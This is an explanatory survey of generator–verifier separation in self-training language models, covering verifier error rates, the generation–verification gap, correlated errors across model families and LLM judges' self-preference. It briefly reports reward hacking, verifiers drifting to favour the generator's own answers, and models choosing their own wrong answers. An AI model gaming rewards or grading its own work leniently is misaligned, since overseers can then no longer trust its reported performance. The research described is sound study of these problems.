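# Separating the generator and the verifier in AI systems that train themselves

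## What are the generator and the verifier, and in what ways can they be separate?

A self-training system is a machine-learning system that improves by learning from its own outputs. Today the system is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text one fragment at a time, and the outputs are often answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Every such system involves two jobs. The generator, also called the solver, the actor or the policy, proposes answers. The verifier judges the answers, and its judgements determine what the generator learns next.

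Almost anything that returns a verdict can serve as a verifier. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) catalogues 42 approaches, including hand-written rules, networks that output a score, language models that write a critique before giving a score, and tools that translate an argument into formal logic and check it. A person can also be the verifier, but is slow. Self-training therefore doesn't have to be as independent as its name suggests. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, so it can still include a teacher model or a separate verifier. This requirement doesn't specify how separate the generator and verifier should be, or in what sense.

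### One round of the loop

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives a small, complete example. The model has four billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes), and the problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with an answer key. A round begins by drawing problems, in this case all 7,473 in the training set. The model then writes eight answers to each, 59,784 in all, with some randomness so that the eight differ. A program compares the final number in each answer with the key, and 46,836 answers, about 78%, match. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the matching answers more probable, and the next round starts with the adjusted model. After five rounds, the model's accuracy on unseen problems had risen from 80.5% to 85.8%.

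Zhang also ran the loop with a stricter verifier, which recomputes the arithmetic in each answer and looks for numbers that contradict earlier steps. In the first round it accepted 30,983 answers and rejected another 15,853 that reached the right number but failed a check on their working. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, though some may be sound answers that were wrongly rejected, because the checks rely on matching patterns in the text. Both runs used the same generator in that round, so their training sets differed only because of the verifiers.

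This kind of fine-tuning copies the good answers and ignores the bad ones. Reinforcement learning uses both. Each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. At each step, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, a program scored all 512, and training compared each answer's reward with the average for its group of 16.

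A constant risk is reward hacking, or raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes it as exploiting loopholes in the reward function. After observing it with reward models (networks that learn to predict a score), DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules for reasoning problems instead.

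### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and the two mistakes harm training in different ways. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. The verifier accepts 36 of the 40 right answers, a true positive rate of 90%, and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 20%. A generator that trains on the 48 accepted answers learns from a set that is 75% right, compared with 40% for its raw output. Rejecting four right answers wastes some computing time and reduces the variety of the training set, while accepting twelve wrong ones means the generator trains on them as if they were correct.

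In general, if a share *a* of the answers is right, and TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates, the share of accepted answers that are right is

*a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR)

which depends on the generator as much as on the verifier. Give the same verifier a harder batch, with only 10 right answers in 100, and it will accept 9 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the training set is now wrong, although the verifier's error rates have not moved at all.

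In practice the rates also vary. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines both rates for a particular pair of solver and verifier, which is sensible because a verifier that catches one model's mistakes can miss another's. This is the main reason to care how closely the solver and verifier are related.

### Degrees of separation

The generator and the verifier are least separate when a model solves a problem and grades its solution in one continuous piece of text. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a model that writes mathematical proofs. The model tended to grade its proofs as correct even when a dedicated verifier easily found flaws.

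With slightly more separation, the same weights do both jobs under different prompts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model is given either a problem to solve or a problem with a candidate solution to mark as correct or incorrect. It marks solutions in a fresh context, but any update that changes the generator also changes the verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the risk that the shared verifier becomes more permissive towards the generator's own answers, so that rewards rise while the answers get no better.

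A frozen copy rules out that kind of drift. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, which is the model as it was before training, from a moving judge, which uses the current weights. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed judge. The original Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, graded the answers of the version in training. It was given only the final answer, so that surrounding commentary could not influence its verdict. On simple integration problems, its false positive and false negative rates were roughly 10% each, measured against a formal checker.

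The generator and verifier are more separate when the verifier gets its own training. The verifier may start from the same base model as the generator or a different one, and it may stop learning after that training or continue. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a verifier, freezes it, and then updates only the generator. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge keeps training alongside the solver.

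The verifier can also come from another model family, which usually means another developer's line of models. In a second experiment, Simonds and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge a Qwen-based generator.

In the most separate arrangements, the verifier is something other than a language model. It may be a program that compares answers with a key, a compiler that runs test cases, or a measurement such as the result of a laboratory experiment. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), each task is a set of examples, and the generator must write a program that fits them. The generator gets some of the examples, and the verifier holds back the rest. Candidate programs that fail any visible example drop out, a learned critic picks one of the survivors, and the hidden examples determine whether that program works.

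A program can be a poor verifier, though. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested rule-based checkers of mathematical answers on correct answers that had been rewritten, which a checker should still accept. On 15,704 answers rewritten with one category of formatting change, one checker rejected half and another rejected 4.4%.

### What exactly is separate?

These arrangements differ in three ways, though they can look like points on a single scale. The first is whether updating the generator's weights also changes the verifier. The second is whether the verifier is likely to be wrong in the same way when the generator is wrong. The third is whether any information about correctness comes from outside the models.

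A verifier that is a frozen copy of the generator has separate weights from the moment training begins, but it starts with exactly the same blind spots. Even a verifier from another company may share many of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even across companies and designs.

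If a verifier works by solving the problem itself and comparing results, every mistake it shares with the generator is a false positive. Using a different type of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between general language models and specialised decision models that graded the same work. Possible causes include shared training material and unstated grading conventions, but the data could not distinguish between them.

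Whether a system has an outside source of truth is also independent of whether its generator and verifier share weights. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the same weights solve problems and judge solutions, but a program scores each verdict against a reference answer, which is an outside source of truth. The judge in *J-Zero* has its own weights and its own initial checkpoint, but the loop uses no external data or human feedback, so any information the judge has about correctness comes from that checkpoint or from the other models in the loop. A recommendation to separate the generator from the verifier could therefore refer to either system.

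### Earlier versions of the split

Researchers worried about networks marking their own work before the practice reached language models. Pseudo-labelling is a way to train a classifier when few examples have labels. The network guesses labels for the rest, then trains on its guesses as if people had supplied them. Some guesses are wrong, and training on a wrong guess makes the network more confident in it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied this confirmation bias in image recognition in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). With 4,000 labelled pictures from a standard dataset, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which curbs overconfidence, cut that to 7.16%. With only 500 labels, blending still left an error rate of 32.10%, so the researchers also required every training batch to contain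 a minimum number of images with real labels. They also mention an earlier remedy that splits the network into a teacher and a student, though the two are only slightly separate because the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

Reinforcement learning had by then divided the roles more thoroughly. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses actions while a critic learns to predict how much reward will follow, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a similar division for images. A generator turns random noise into pictures, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a picture came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. The two networks have separate weights but train in alternation. If the generator trains too long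 against an unchanged discriminator, it can start producing nearly the same picture from many different inputs. In theory, training ends when the generator's pictures match the real ones and the discriminator gives every picture a probability of one half.

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) pointed out that GANs and actor-critic methods route information the same way. Only the judging network receives the rewards or real images directly, and the other network must learn about them through it. Any errors in the judging network are therefore passed on to the other. An actor that trains against a mistaken critic may never try the actions that would have exposed the mistake. Practitioners in both fields had also found that it helps to freeze one network for a while when it gets too far ahead of the other.

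In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied the split to language models solving school mathematics problems, and published the GSM8K dataset to do so. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second GPT-3 model to predict the label. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They kept the two models separate for a practical reason, to stop the generator from overfitting, and thought that one model could "in principle" do both jobs.

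Their verifier only chose among finished answers, and the generator never learned from its scores. Even so, results improved only up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They attributed the decline to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

### Why the question matters now

A bright middle-school student can solve every problem in GSM8K, so labels for it were easy to get. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why useful labels are becoming harder to get. Experts are few and their labels are expensive, and once a model matches people in some field, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve it.

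*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows the change happening within one project. Mathematicians scored the proofs that trained the first verifier. As the problems got harder and the errors subtler, scoring took longer, and Shao and colleagues replaced it with an automatic procedure for the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each proof many times, further runs checked whether the flaws it reported were real, and the results became the labels for the next verifier. Using a lot of computing power at test time, the finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which they could check because experts were still able to mark the proofs.

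## Why can a model learn from checking its own answers?

A model that grades its own answers gets no new facts from the grading, as it would if a program compared them with an answer key. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model can't create information by reworking what it already has. Yet several groups have trained language models on their own graded answers, without outside feedback, and the models improved. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this puzzle in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*.

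The usual explanation is that a model has knowledge it usually fails to use, and that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the extreme example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Jason Wei makes the same point about Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Solving a puzzle can mean trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial.

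The date of a treaty, by contrast, comes with no working to check, and a model that doesn't know the year has little to compare a proposed year with. If this account is right, self-checking should help a lot with puzzles and hardly at all with dates. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this, though there are some surprises for both puzzles and dates.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into something measurable. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of generator *f*'s answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A verifier *g* rates each answer, and a rule turns the rating into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". Write *f*[*g*] for the generator's answers after this reweighting. The generation-verification gap is

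gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

and in pure self-improvement *f* and *g* are the same model. Their illustration has five answers to a question about babysitting pay, three of them right. The verifier keeps three answers, two of them right, so accuracy goes from 60% to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

That verifier is not very good. It throws out one of the three right answers and keeps one of the two wrong ones. To see why it helps anyway, take a single question and a verifier that only accepts or rejects. With *a* again standing for the share of answers that are right, the definition reduces to

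gap = *a*(1 − *a*)(TPR − FPR) / (share of answers accepted)

The gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers at even a slightly higher rate than wrong ones. It is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, because filtering then can't change the share that are right. Training must also copy the filtered answers faithfully, because the model is guaranteed to improve by at least the gap minus whatever the copying loses.

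The plain gap is hard to compare across models, because a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question and then averages over all questions.

They measured both on base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and judged each answer once. The smallest models gained almost nothing. Qwen-1.5 with half a billion weights solved 11% of the GSM8K problems, but when it scored its answers from 1 to 10, the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

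With this scoring method, the relative gap grew with the computation spent on pre-training. In the Qwen-2 family it was 1.6% for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 10.0% at 1.5 billion, 13.7% at 7 billion and 14.3% at 72 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap had no such trend, and was slightly smaller at 72 billion weights (2.1 points) than at 1.5 billion (2.8).

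I would not lean on the straight line too heavily.

The rise is uneven in the Qwen-1.5 family, where the relative gap falls from 6.9% at 4 billion weights to 5.5% at 7 billion. In an appendix, Song and colleagues also tested models trained further to follow instructions, the kind most people use. Two of the three families showed no scaling, and the third had only three models.

The gap generally grows with the strength of the verifier and shrinks with the strength of the generator, whose errors become harder to spot. When the smallest Qwen-2 model judged its own answers by labelling them correct or incorrect, the gap was 3.4 points. It was 24.9 points when the largest model, with 72 billion weights, judged the smallest model's answers. The largest model gained only 2.4 points from judging its own answers, and lost 4.1 when the smallest model judged them.

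Repeated rounds soon stop helping. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion weights. After one round, two models improved by more than their gap predicted. Fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format, so some of their early improvement didn't come from better judgement.

The rounds also raised the chance that a single answer was right but lowered the chance that at least one of many answers was right, probably because the model settles on wrong answers that its verifier accepts. This drop disappeared when Song and colleagues used the true labels as the verifier. It remained when the 72-billion-weight model judged the 7-billion-weight one, so a stronger verifier was not enough to prevent it.

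### Puzzles and facts

Self-checking worked poorly for most models on Sudoku, even though a short program can easily check a solution. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 with 72 billion weights solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, so filtering roughly tripled its accuracy. The 7-billion-weight version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudoku grids, though they offer this only as an explanation after the fact.

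The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly. As expected for factual questions, filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this result in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. They then tested whether each model could state a fact, and whether it could accept the correct version and reject a false one. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. During later training on unrelated facts, their ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

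The same pattern appears in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. There is no such gap for well-documented facts, which the model can both recall and check. With obscure facts, such as old lottery numbers, it may be unable to do either.

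So there can be a gap for facts, but it may be of little use in self-training. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers rather than having models filter their own, as Song and colleagues did. A model that never writes the right score has no correct answer to select, even if it would recognise one. It may also find its own mistakes harder to reject than those a researcher has planted.

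After training on an updated fact, models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training text included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often omits this too. A verifier with this problem can't filter out outdated answers.

### Sharpening

Even when no new information enters, training can shift probability towards the answers that score highest on the model's own measure of quality. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, and they call the measure a self-reward. The self-reward can be a grade that the model gives when prompted to act as a judge, but their theory mostly uses a simpler measure, the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

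A model needs training to produce the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one fragment at a time. Suppose 60% of its answers begin with A and split evenly among three continuations, so that each complete answer has a probability of 20%. The other 40% begin with B, and nine-tenths of those continue in the same way, giving that answer a probability of 36%. If the model chooses the most likely fragment at each step, it starts with A and misses the most likely answer. Finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for all cases, but computing the probability of an answer that is already written is easy.

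One way to sharpen is to sample many answers to each question, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on those. Another is reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result of the second method is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(self-reward / β)

If the self-reward is the log-probability and β is 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% end up at about 67%, 17% and 17%, so the most likely answer becomes more likely and the ranking stays the same.

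The search for good answers therefore happens once, during training, and afterwards the model produces them more directly. This fits the data-processing inequality because the model gains no new information and only needs less computation to use what it already contained. It also means that sharpening a confidently wrong model makes it give wrong answers more often. The same problem can occur when the reward is agreement with a majority vote.

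To test whether a model's most probable answers tend to be right, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one, using seven models and six tasks. This often beat choosing the most probable token at each step, and fine-tuning on the selected answers kept much of the gain in the cases they tried. For one small model on MATH, a set of competition problems, correct answers had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

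The original model must also have enough coverage, meaning a reasonable chance of producing good answers. If a good answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 50 will almost never contain it. Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough coverage, the fine-tuning method is about as efficient as any method can be in the worst case. Reinforcement learning designed to explore unlikely answers can work with less coverage.

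### How the gap closes over time

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a pair of equations to describe the course of training. They measure the solver by its uncertainty *U*ₛ, the average negative log-probability of an answer the model has just sampled. The verifier's uncertainty *U*ᵥ is the same quantity for a selected answer. To select it, the model samples several answers, discards those it grades poorly, and keeps the one it is most certain of, adjusted for length. Lower values are better for both, and the gap is *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ.

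The central assumption is that the gap drives both numbers down:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α*E*  and  d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β*E*,  with *E* ≈ *kG* − *b*

Here *t* counts passes through the training data, and α and β determine how strongly each role responds, with α assumed to be larger. The constants *k* and *b* come from treating the unknown relation between the gap and its driving force *E* as a straight line. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the gap alone, whose solution is

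*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) e^(−*k*(α−β)*t*) + *b*/*k*

where *G*₀ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks quickly at first and then levels off, possibly above zero. The solver's uncertainty follows the same kind of curve towards a limit:

final *U*ₛ = initial *U*ₛ − (α / (α − β)) × (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*)

Suppose *b* is zero, α is twice β, the solver starts at 10 and the verifier at 8. Both end at 6. If the solver starts at 11 instead, with the verifier still at 8, both end at 5. Taken literally, the equations imply that starting with a worse solver gives a better result, because the wider gap makes both roles improve more. Sun and colleagues take the benefit of a wide initial gap as support for their intuition, but it's hard to believe that making a solver worse would help in practice.

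Over ten passes through the training data, exponential curves fitted the uncertainties of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because training directly minimises *U*ᵥ, so uncertainty is expected to fall, and an exponential curve with adjustable constants will fit many processes that level off. Sun and colleagues describe their model of training as phenomenological, meaning that it summarises how training proceeds without deriving this from the workings of the network.

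The equations also suggest that outside help should work by improving the verifier, which reopens the gap. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Compared with self-improvement alone, this raised MATH scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for a small Llama model. On GSM8K, where the small models' own selected answers were already about as good as DeepSeek-V3's, the changes were +0.1 and −0.8. The timing of the outside answers (early, late or spread evenly) changed scores by at most 2.2 points.

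### Is checking easier in general?

All these accounts assume that judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, disputes the general version of this claim in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. People often support the general version with P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve efficiently. NP is the class for which it can efficiently check a proof that the answer is yes. Wentworth objects that NP includes only problems that are easy to check, so the conjecture can't show that checking is easy for other problems.

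His counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

Several commenters replied that the example changes the meaning of "verify". A checker for an NP problem receives a proof along with the claim, while Wentworth's checker receives only a program. If the programmer has to attach a proof that the program stops, checking is mechanical. Similarly, it is hard to recognise a number as the product of two large primes unless its maker also supplies the primes. A checker can require such evidence and reject anything submitted without it.

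Another commenter pointed out that, for a given yes-or-no problem, checking an answer is never harder than solving the problem if we are free to choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. If P ≠ NP, checking is far easier than solving for some problems.

That result holds for problems in general, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. The theory describes how hard the worst cases get as problems grow, but even on small four-by-four Sudoku grids, all but the largest language models gained little or nothing from checking their own answers. The result also doesn't help when nobody can state the test an answer must pass. A comment under Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves the buyer's long-term values, a criterion no one knows how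 to write as a formula.

In practice, it is less clear that checking is easier than generating. Defenders of the premise note that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one. Critics in the thread answered that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake, and that writing secure software is easier than establishing that it is secure. The defenders replied that a security flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points it out. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes the same case for AI assistance in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, arguing that a person can judge a model's bug report much more easily than find the bug alone. But another commenter objected that confirming and fixing reported flaws one by one never establishes that none are left.

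Wentworth's best guess is that this disagreement accounts for most of the difference between his views on AI and those of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, because how much work people can safely delegate depends on who is right. Self-training requires much less than either side is debating, since the verifier only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones among those this generator writes for these problems. The designer can choose problems where that holds.

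According to *LLM verification* (2025), checking whether code passes a specific test takes little effort, while checking whether it fulfils its specification takes a lot. A generator trained on the test results learns to pass tests, but it may still fail to meet the specification in ways the tests don't cover.

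## Does it matter which model does the checking?

In Song and colleagues' experiments, a small Qwen model gained far more when the largest Qwen model judged its answers than when it judged them itself. The large model was more capable and also made different mistakes, and the comparison can't show which of these helped. The distinction matters when choosing a verifier, because the model least like the generator may also be a worse judge.

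Lu and colleagues tested many more pairings, using 37 open models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. The nine benchmarks ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to common sense and graduate-level science. Each verifier received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it in writing, and marked it correct or incorrect. The main comparison used 21 models that had been trained further after the base stage, from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. Each model judged its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in other families.

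### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues scored each pairing by its verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the earlier example of 100 answers, 40% were right before filtering and 75% after it, so the verifier gain is 35 percentage points.

Now suppose the verifier shares many of the generator's misconceptions, and this raises its false positive rate from 20% to 50%. It still accepts 36 of the 40 right answers, but it accepts 30 of the 60 wrong ones instead of 12. Only 36 of the 66 accepted answers, or 55%, are right, and the gain drops to 15 points.

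Verifier gain estimates the improvement from having a generator keep answering until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues checked the estimate on all 144 pairings of 12 models, and it tracked the real improvement more closely as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten. The measure pools the answers to all problems, whereas Song and colleagues' gap treats each problem separately. Part of a verifier's gain can therefore come from rejecting most answers to hard problems, which makes the training set cleaner but doesn't find the best answer to any of those problems.

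### Checking within and across families

The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, a little larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest solvers.

Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they had higher false positive rates than weak solvers when judging their own answers or those of closely related models. Their rates were slightly lower than those of weak solvers when judging answers from other model families. Accuracy hides the higher rates because most of a strong model's answers are right, so a verifier that accepts nearly all of them will usually be correct.

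Lu and colleagues also measured how alike two models' solutions were, by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. In the 108 cross-family pairings, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was smaller. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, gave the same pattern.

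Reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to a correct answer, widened the difference. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for the Qwen2.5 family and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, self-checking then had a higher false positive rate and a smaller gain, but the models became more useful as verifiers for other families.

Some of the contrast arises because the models were checking different solvers' answers. A strong model checking its own answers has few mistakes to catch, but the cross-family average includes many weaker solvers that make more. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) shows how little a verifier can sometimes add over voting. When three large models each answered GSM8K problems four times, a majority vote was right 96.9% of the time, and a perfect selector would have reached only 99.0%.

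The family labels are also imperfect, because the DeepSeek models in Lu and colleagues' study are Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the cross-family pairs are therefore closely related, which probably makes the advantage of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

### Does self-checking improve with scale?

These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative benefit of self-checking grows with pre-training. Lu and colleagues point out that Song's study used older models. In Lu's data, the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more from self-checking than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did.

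They hypothesize that the newer models already check their work while solving, so a separate check would repeat what the model has just done. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one of these phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across four model families that differ in many other ways. The search also counted the word "wait", which may reflect style as much as real checking. If the explanation is right, a larger model can be better at checking and still gain less from a separate round of self-checking. Song and colleagues' trend would then apply mainly to models that don't yet check themselves as they write.

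### The verifier must also be good enough

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) measured how often a model can find the right answer among its own attempts. The test used 86 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number and marking is exact. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was right for 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a right one for only 41.9%.

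Self-selection still helped, recovering 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that one attempt would have been right about 35% of the time. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. The stronger of the two generators had the wider gap between what it could produce and what it could select, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Jain then tested verifiers from another model family. A stronger one raised accuracy by 3.5 points over self-selection, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. However, the test had only 86 problems, so these changes amount to three more correct answers and two fewer. The conclusion is more convincing alongside Song and colleagues' finding that the largest Qwen-2 model lost accuracy when the smallest one judged its outputs.

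Kim and colleagues show how a weak judge does this damage. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. Whenever the judge was wrong and the other model was right, the right answer was marked wrong. Judges therefore underrated models more accurate than themselves. They overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct.

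Models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models choose between a right and a wrong answer. Across the models, the correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming.

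### Independence against competence

A formula shows how the two qualities combine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge the same false claims. If the first accepts a share *p*₁ of them and the second a share *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

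The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The rest of the overlap arises because the errors tend to fall on the same claims.

Suppose the two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They will both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that the correlation drops to 0.26, reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate reduces the share to 6.3%. Without that gain in accuracy, the correlation would have to fall to about 0.15 to get the same result.

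The correlations in this example are the within-family and cross-family averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims on average when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, cross-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

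This result contradicts Lu and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims that neither model had written, and errors may correlate more when one model judges another's answers. Still, the result is a good reason to measure a verifier's false positive rate on the generator's own answers before trusting the verifier because it comes from a different developer.

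Adding more verifiers runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges and an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so together they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two further sets of items, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

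All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. Some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only two independent votes on a separate test, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

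### Do models favour their own answers?

One possible reason for shared errors is self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own output above other output of equal quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found self-preference in three models that judged summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could also distinguish its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own writing, the models' self-preference rose or fell accordingly.

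Summaries have no answer key, so it is hard to tell when a model's preference for its own summary is justified. Chen and colleagues instead used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. They found that strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. On a set of competition problems, when only one of the two answers was correct and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 preferred its own, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

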